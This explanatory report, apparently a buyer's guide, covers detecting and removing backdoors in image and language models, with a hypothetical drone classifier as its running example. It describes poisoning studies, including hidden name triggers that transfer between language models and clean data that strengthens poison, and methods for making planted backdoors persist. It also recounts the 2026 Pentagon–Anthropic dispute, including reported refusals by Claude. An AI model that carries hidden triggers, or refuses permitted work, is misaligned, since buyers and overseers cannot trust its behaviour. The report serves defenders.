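Training the agents not to obey the second trigger then disabled most of the surviving backdoors. In one version, the agents learned to carry on with the user's task when they saw the second trigger. The original backdoor's attack success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and the agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks was about four percentage points lower. In another version, the agents learned to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action, and the attack success rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

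An attacker can make backdoors harder to erase by planting several. When a model already had two to four, planting another erased each of the originals only about 36% of the time.

These results may be too favourable to the defender. The backdoors made the agents write phrases such as "Magic location detected!" before acting, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. The original backdoor never fully persisted when the defender's trigger was of the same type as the attacker's, but a real attacker would have no reason to include such a phrase. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of a model that now behaved normally.

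### Pruning

Pruning disables selected neurons by setting their weights to zero. If trigger inversion has found a pattern that fools the drone model, the buyer can prune the neurons that respond to it. Without a pattern, the buyer can run clean images through the model and prune neurons that stay almost inactive. This assumes the backdoor uses spare neurons, as Lazarus does.

Other backdoors use some of the same neurons as normal recognition, so pruning enough of them to stop the backdoor also reduces the model's accuracy. Fine-pruning combines pruning with fine-tuning, which can restore some of the lost accuracy. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the combination weakened or removed some backdoors, though either step alone could fail against a sophisticated attack.

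### Distillation into a new model

In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to copy the answers of an existing one (the teacher). The drone buyer could run 100,000 unlabelled images through the contractor's model and train a student on the results. This takes no labelling and can work without access to the weights, though the contract would have to permit it. If no army truck in the images has a panel, the student gets no examples of the backdoor to copy. It still learns the teacher's ordinary mistakes.

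But a teacher model can pass on behaviour through answers that seem unrelated to it. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a language model instructed to answer in German wrote thousands of lists of numbers. Student models trained on a mixture of these lists and ordinary ones then gave German answers to most prompts that contained the name Michael, although the training data contained no German.

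Earlier research found that this kind of transfer, known as subliminal learning, requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights. The drone buyer therefore needs to know which pretrained model the contractor used, so that it can start the student from a different one. Even this may not be enough, because *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes poisoned text that made different models more favourable to Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan.

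Some methods use distillation to repair the old model instead of replacing it. Reese and colleagues describe one in which a teacher model guides the suspect model's fine-tuning by indicating which parts of each image to attend to. The method needed only 5% of the clean training data. It takes far fewer resources than training a new student, but the repaired model keeps many of its old weights.

### Training from scratch

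Training a new model from scratch removes any backdoor that an insider edited into the contractor's weights or that came from a pretrained model. But if the government reuses the contractor's 100,000 images, including the 250 images of army trucks with panels and false labels, the new model will probably learn the same backdoor. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, the 250 poisoned documents worked on models trained from scratch.

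Relabelling the images would take about 280 hours of work and correct those trucks, but it wouldn't help against poison with correct labels. The government could collect its own images instead of using the contractor's. A smaller collection might produce a less accurate model, though, and the government's annotators could also make mistakes or take bribes.

Reusing the contractor's training code or compiler could bring back a backdoor hidden in either. Many projects that claim to train from scratch actually start from a public pretrained model, because learning to recognise edges and shapes from drone footage alone takes far more data. Training entirely from scratch is feasible for a small classifier, but few buyers could afford it for a large language model.

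### TrojAI's removal rounds

After its early rounds on detection, TrojAI tested ways of removing backdoors. The evaluators gave each team's software a set of models, some with backdoors and some without, and sometimes a little data. They then measured how the models behaved after treatment. The main score, fidelity, combines the reduction in the attack success rate (ASR) with the share of accuracy that the model keeps:

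fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

For a clean model the first part counts as 1, so the score depends only on accuracy.

Suppose a treatment lowers the drone backdoor's attack success rate from 95% to 5% and the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. Its fidelity is 0.947 × 0.948, or 0.90. A treatment that lowers the attack success rate only to 10% but leaves accuracy unchanged scores 0.89. The scores are almost equal, but the first model no longer meets the contract's 95% accuracy requirement, and the backdoor still works twice as often in the second. A buyer therefore needs to see both the attack success rate and the accuracy.

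Reese and colleagues give these results for three methods on street-sign classifiers:

| Method | Attack success rate after treatment | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting the model's internal activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 to 0.97 |

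A ministry that pruned every model as a precaution would badly damage the clean ones. The most successful method uses a second network, which compares the model's activity on a new image with its activity on 300 reference images and corrects the new activity if necessary. The team trained this network on 288 similar classifiers, half of them backdoored, and included images with the triggers. A buyer facing an unfamiliar backdoor wouldn't have such close examples. Using reference images from a different domain raised the attack success rate to 29%.

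Backdoors were harder to disable in language models. In December 2024, the best entry on the leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52 and left the backdoors working 66% of the time on average. The entry that reduced the attack success rate most, to 40.5%, also lowered the models' score on a four-option general-knowledge test to 25%, no better than guessing.

Reese and colleagues single out two methods of changing the weights as promising. One of them, Selective Amnesia, makes a model forget everything and then restores only its main task. The buyer would first train the drone model on clean images labelled "military" or "civilian" at random, until it lost both its normal ability and the backdoor. Training on a small set of correctly labelled images would then restore the normal ability. Those images don't show the panel, so nothing in them would teach the model the backdoor again.

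The other method relies on neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in the training of large networks. The features of images with the same label become nearly identical, and the groups for different labels spread out as evenly as possible. With K labels, the cosine of the angle between any two groups is −1/(K − 1), so if there are only two labels, their groups point in opposite directions. Backdoors disturb this symmetry. The method replaces the final layer with a randomly oriented but perfectly symmetrical one, freezes it, and fine-tunes the other layers on a few clean images, which needn't come from the original training data.

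Neither method requires knowing the trigger, so both would suit the drone buyer. But no current method can guarantee that it has removed a backdoor completely, according to Reese and colleagues.

### Results on harder images

Published success rates for backdoor defences may also be too optimistic. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on such defences. Over 73% of the defences were tested on small, simple image collections, such as handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet, a collection of over a million varied photographs. Only about 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence, and about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

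The researchers then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. On ImageNet, only a method called Metasift stopped the backdoors and kept accuracy high. The other methods mostly left the backdoor working or made the model useless. Metasift screens data before training, so buyers can't use it if they have only the finished model.

Some defences also ruined models that had no backdoor. On a mid-sized image collection, clean models averaged about 82% accuracy after the gentlest defence, 40% after another and 4% after the harshest. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and careful tuning would probably have made some perform better. But a buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't tune a defence by checking whether the backdoor still works.

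### Mixing government and contractor data

To save money, the government might train a model on its own clean images together with the contractor's. Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean images can sometimes strengthen the effect of any poison in the contractor's data instead of diluting it.

In the experiment with German, the researchers trained students on 5,000 lists written by the German-speaking teacher for prompts containing the name Michael. These students never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the students answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps didn't have this effect, so longer training wasn't the cause.

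The likely explanation is that the 5,000 lists alone don't show whether German goes with Michael or with lists of numbers. The additional lists show that number tasks don't call for German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula for the share of the behaviour that the student shows when it sees the trigger:

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to train the model to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. Clean data with q = 0 adds nothing, which is consistent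 with the finding that general instruction data produced no German answers.

The team also tested a small image classifier. They took 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch in one corner and labelled them "7". They trained the classifier on these and on correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on a 5, 6, 8 or 9, the classifier labelled it "7" only 9.8% of the time. After they added 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

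The patch almost always worked on the digits 0 to 4, with or without the additional pictures. The clean data therefore spread an existing backdoor to digits that the researchers had never poisoned. In the drone case, a backdoor planted with pictures of army trucks might similarly spread to tanks.

The government should test models trained on the exact mixture of contractor and government images it plans to use. If it trains a trial model on the contractor's images alone, it could find no backdoor and then create a working one by adding its own images. Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing features that reveal each example's source before mixing the data. For drone images, these might include a camera's date stamp or an unusual image size. They haven't tested whether this helps.

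The study doesn't justify avoiding clean data in general. The researchers built the poison themselves and tested only the digit classifier and two small language models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights. They didn't test the first stage of training or full fine-tuning of larger models. The effect also depended on the optimiser and required a minimum amount of poison. With very little poison, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again. These experiments can't show how often the effect would occur in a large vision model trained on real footage.

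### Checking whether the backdoor is gone

After treatment, the drone buyer can run the 3,000 test images again. If accuracy has fallen from 96% to 95.5%, the treatment has done little harm, but the images contain no triggers, so they can't show whether the backdoor still works.

Suppose the backdoor now works only 5% of the time. In 100 encounters with army trucks carrying the panel, the model will fail five times on average. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, if the encounters are independent. That may be harmless if the enemy needs to hide a whole convoy, but not if a single missed truck is enough. Huang and colleagues counted a backdoor as erased if it worked no more than 5% of the time, so this one could have passed their test.

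A buyer who knows the trigger can measure how much of the backdoor remains. If the model processes 59 triggered images without a failure, the buyer can be 95% confident that the attack success rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 images. If the buyer has only an approximate pattern from trigger inversion, the model may no longer respond to that pattern but still respond to the real trigger panel.

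Inspecting the treated model again may not show whether the backdoor is gone, because some of TrojAI's best language-model detectors did much worse on backdoors that worked less reliably. A treatment that only weakens a backdoor could therefore make it harder to find.

The government can also test a treatment such as retraining by planting its own backdoor in a copy of the model, applying the treatment and measuring how well the backdoor still works. The treatment is too weak if this test backdoor survives. Even a treatment that removes it may leave an attacker's backdoor in place, since a contractor who planted one would have had more time and data to do it.

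### Defences while the model runs

Some defences leave the model unchanged and are meant to prevent a triggered failure from doing harm. The buyer can use them without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

One option is to filter the inputs. A TrojAI team blurred images before classification, because many triggers consist of sharp, fine detail. Blurring could erase a single bright pixel, but a roof panel ten pixels wide would survive any blur that left the trucks recognisable. Another filter runs the model five times on the same image, with different neurons switched off at random. A triggered image may stand out because the model's confidence varies less between runs than on clean images.

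Images that a filter rejects have to go to a person. If the drone sees 10,000 vehicles a day and the filter wrongly rejects 5% of them, analysts have to check 500 images daily. Human review may be acceptable for reconnaissance but too slow for a system that warns of incoming missiles.

The buyer could also check the colour camera's model against a separate model that uses another sensor, such as a thermal camera. A panel that is bright orange to a colour camera may hardly show on a thermal one. If the panel fools the colour model 90% of the time, and the thermal model misses 10% of army trucks for unrelated reasons, both miss the same truck only 9% of the time. An operator can look at any vehicle on which the models disagree. On ordinary vehicles, if the colour model is wrong 4% of the time and the thermal model 10%, they will disagree about 13% of the time, again assuming independent errors.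 An enemy who knows about both sensors could heat the panel to make it show on the thermal camera, but would also need a backdoor or another weakness in the thermal model.

A third approach is to run models from several suppliers on the same image and take a majority vote. If one of a drone's three models has the roof-panel backdoor, the other two can outvote it. The drone needs enough computing power and electricity to run all three, and the government has to pay for them.

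The vote fails if at least two models share the backdoor. This can happen even if the suppliers have never dealt with each other, because they may have started from the same pretrained model or downloaded the same poisoned images. Different designs don't necessarily prevent this, since the Reagan trigger worked across models. All three drone models might then label the truck civilian, and their agreement would make the operator more confident in the wrong answer. Before relying on a vote, the buyer should check the suppliers' provenance records for shared datasets and pretrained models, though gaps in those records could hide a common source.

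## Grounds for trusting or excluding a supplier

The drone buyer can test the contractor's model, scan its weights, check its records and retrain it, and still not know whether the model has a backdoor. The buyer then has to decide how far to trust the contractor. That decision depends on whether the contractor has a motive for sabotage, who owns it, whether it can access the model after delivery, how well it protects its data and weights, and how its earlier products have turned out.

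The answers affect how far a buyer can trust a model that passes inspection, though they aren't direct evidence about its weights. Suppose the buyer puts the chance of a backdoor at 1% for an ordinary contractor and 10% for one that a hostile state owns. If a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, a pass lowers the first figure to 0.1% and the second to 1.2%. The state-owned contractor's model is still slightly more likely to have a backdoor after passing than the ordinary contractor's was before inspection. The 1% and 10% are guesses, however, because no backdoored military model is publicly known and nobody has the data to estimate either figure.

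### Two US laws on supply-chain risk

US law lets officials exclude a supplier over a risk of sabotage, without proof that sabotage has happened. Two statutes give them this power. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it worried that a globalised computer industry had left military networks open to attack, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The newer one, 41 U.S.C. 4713, dates from 2018 and applies to federal agencies generally. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) sets out the newer statute's terms.

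| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might do the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it | The same, or extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| What it protects | National security systems, including those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology that agencies use |
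| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance, though the Constitution may | Notice and a chance to respond, which an agency can delay in an emergency |

Under both statutes, officials must first determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

A contractor that trained the drone model to ignore trucks with a roof panel would plainly have introduced an unwanted function. Most real cases would be less clear, because officials would be judging what a supplier might do. The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" mattered in 2026, when the Pentagon used both statutes against the same American company.

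### The dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. A Pentagon agency cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. The Pentagon held that military decisions belong to the government and that no supplier should be able to veto lawful operations. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If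 it refused, he said, the Pentagon would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under both statutes.

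The reasons given in the California case came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain backdoors. He also cited Anthropic's contract terms, its statements to the press, and its leaders' questions about the use of Claude in a military operation.

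Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under the newer statute go only to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. A California judge suspended the first designation on 26 March, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the two rulings together meant that Anthropic could work with other agencies but not the Pentagon, and that defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

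### What the two courts decided

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the first designation was unlawful. She held that the older statute is aimed at covert acts by an adversary, and that an open disagreement over contract terms is neither covert nor sabotage. She also found that Hegseth had not seriously considered less intrusive measures and that the government had punished Anthropic for constitutionally protected speech. The Pentagon remained free to buy its AI from another supplier.

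On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under the newer statute. They also rejected the constitutional claims, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's opinions on regulating AI. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

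The rulings can both stand, since they concern different statutes, but the judges also disagreed about what makes a supplier risky.

**Access after delivery.** Michael's memo relied mainly on the danger that Anthropic would interfere with Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not, and the government offered nothing to rebut it. The company hands over a finished model and cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to install it. By the summer, the government's lawyers had stopped relying on remote access and were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

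In summarising its reasons, the D.C. Circuit majority pointed to restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery. These had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

Lin read similar facts differently. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version when it had prompts refused in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The two limits on military use existed only in the contract, so Anthropic could not enforce them through the software. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the overseas operation.

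**Opaque models.** The government argued that nobody can fully see how an AI model works, so a new version could contain flaws that are hard to detect. But it conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the argument gave no reason to single out Anthropic, because many suppliers of military software could try to secretly add unwanted functions.

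The D.C. Circuit judges gave opacity more weight at the hearing in May. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it was still unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Lin also noted that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model with prompts resembling its intended uses, and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability. That finding concerned the evidence in one lawsuit, and such tests can't rule out a backdoor in Claude or a competitor's model.

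The government said it could not trust Anthropic to keep its models sound because of the company's hostility in the press. Lin found no "articulable basis" for expecting sabotage and doubted that officials expected it themselves. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, and the government later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model.

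Anthropic's motives did not matter to the D.C. Circuit majority. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean any skilful control, with or without ill intent. Henderson's dissent dealt only with this question. Henderson argued that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who use deception, and warned that the majority's reading makes any contractor a supply-chain risk if it can and will enforce restrictions the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

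The majority's concern is a practical one for a commander, because a model that refuses an order in the middle of a battle has failed, whatever the reason. The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the appeal, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology is a danger even if the supplier intends no sabotage. A buyer can look for refusals in advance by trying the tasks the supplier has said it restricts, but doesn't know what to try when looking for a backdoor.

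### A designation is not evidence of a backdoor

Nobody in either case presented a trigger, a suspicious scan or a corrupted file. Michael wrote in his memo that Claude might contain backdoors, but the government's record included no explanation of how they would work. The Pentagon audited the Anthropic software it already had, and its lawyers didn't claim that the audit had found anything malicious. The court wasn't asked whether Claude contains backdoors, so its August ruling doesn't show that Claude is free of them.

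On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own records describe different threats. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

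### Excluding models by country of origin

A government can also exclude every supplier from a given country. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) covers Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published it to announce the results of an inquiry that had begun in April with letters to American companies.

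The chairmen compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that a model may be harder to remove because a company can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes an example from the report. The company behind Cursor, a popular coding tool, built its flagship model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and the public found out only when an independent developer recognised it.

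The chairmen make 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, set a standard for recording where models come from, and fund American open-weight alternatives. Bot Mutiny adds that the ban would allow a few waivers.

The chairmen's foreword and these press accounts don't describe any backdoor found in a Chinese model, though the report also has a classified annex. The closest finding is that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. That resembles a backdoor, because something in the input makes the output worse, but it could also be a natural trojan, such as a side effect of training the models to avoid those topics. The finding doesn't show that anyone planted the weakness,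 but a buyer should reject such a model for sensitive coding work either way.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widely used Chinese models can spread security weaknesses and give Beijing leverage even if the Chinese government does nothing. This is a reason for caution even if no one has sabotaged the models.

Some of the objections come from China. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who call the inquiry politically driven and say it will raise costs for Americans. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but the chairmen accept that no American open-weight model yet offers the same combination of price and performance.

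Other objections come from the report's own evidence. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports the committees' view that running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. DoorDash, a food delivery company, told the committees that it could take six months to replace one deeply embedded model but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Switching models is much easier than replacing equipment on thousands of radio masts.

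A ban can also steer a buyer towards a model that is harder to inspect. Suppose the drone buyer is choosing between a Chinese model with public weights and an American one that it can only query. It can run weight analysis and trigger inversion only on the Chinese model. However, inspection may reveal little if the attacker is capable.

Excluding Chinese models still makes sense for a weapon that might be used against China, because the Chinese government would gain from a hidden failure and the chairmen say that the country's developers increasingly answer to it. The argument is weaker for software that sorts invoices. In both cases, the ban works only if the buyer can find out which model a product is built on. The Cursor example suggests that this is difficult without provenance evidence.

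### Loyal companies with disloyal staff or poisoned data

An enemy could bribe one of a drone contractor's annotators, or poison a public dataset that the contractor uses, even if the contractor is American, patriotic and on excellent terms with the Pentagon.

| Reason for trusting the contractor | What it makes less likely | Help against a bribed annotator | Help against poisoned outside data or models |
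|---|---|---|---|
| No motive for sabotage | A backdoor that the company's managers ordered | None | None |
| Friendly ownership | Pressure on the company from a hostile government | Little, since an enemy can approach staff directly | None |
| No access after delivery | Later changes to the installed model | None, if the backdoor was there at delivery | None, for the same reason |
| Good security | Break-ins, and changes by one person acting alone | Some, if a second person checks the labels | Some, if staff check what they download |
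| A clean record | Repeated carelessness | Little | Little |

A large workforce makes the insider problem worse. If 200 people can change the drone model's data or weights, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working for an enemy, the chance that at least one does is about 2%, however loyal the supplier's owners are. Requiring a second person to approve every change helps, because the enemy then needs two agents, or one agent and a careless colleague.

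A clean record is limited evidence that a contractor's models are free of backdoors. If a contractor has delivered 20 models and nobody has found a backdoor in any of them, its true rate of backdoored models could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, even if the inspections never missed one. Real inspections do miss backdoors, so the upper limit is higher in practice. A contractor's record is better evidence of how it behaves when something goes wrong, such as whether it reports a break-in promptly.

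Excluding a country doesn't cut off shared sources of training data either. Bot Mutiny's account of the House report cites an estimate that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories. US agencies also believe that leading Chinese developers trained their models on answers taken from American models. If an enemy bribed an annotator at one of those labelling firms to mislabel data, the false labels could end up in models from both countries.

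### What a buyer can reasonably demand

The buyer shouldn't demand a guarantee that the model has no backdoor. An honest contractor can't know that, and a dishonest one would sign anyway. The buyer can instead ask for things that it can check, or that would make an attack harder:

- Tests that the buyer designs and runs itself, on data the contractor has never seen.
- The weights, or at least a chance for an independent laboratory to inspect them at the contractor's premises.
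- A list of every restriction that the contractor has deliberately trained into the model, so that testers can recognise an intended refusal.
- The names of the pretrained models, outside datasets and labelling firms that the contractor used, with a duty to tell the buyer if any of them turns out to be compromised.
- Approval by two people for each change to the data or weights, with a log that neither can edit.
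- No connection between the installed model and the contractor, and no new version until the buyer has tested it.
- Help with moving to another supplier, which Amodei repeatedly offered the Pentagon during the dispute.

The Pentagon's arrangement with Anthropic already met some of these demands. Pentagon testers and outside cloud companies evaluated each new Claude model. Anthropic responded to feedback but didn't run or supervise the tests.

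The drone buyer should hide its 3,000 ordinary test images from the contractor. It should also report only overall results on them, because a contractor that learns which images its model got wrong can correct those cases without improving the model in general. The buyer should test the next version of the model on new images.

The second is the list of markings that the buyer will add to pictures of army trucks as guesses at the trigger. Secrecy matters more here, because a malicious contractor that knew the 200 markings could choose a trigger that wasn't among them. Without the list, it risks choosing a marking that the buyer will test. The buyer should therefore draw up the list without the contractor's help and change it for each new version, since a marking missing from last year's list may be on this year's.
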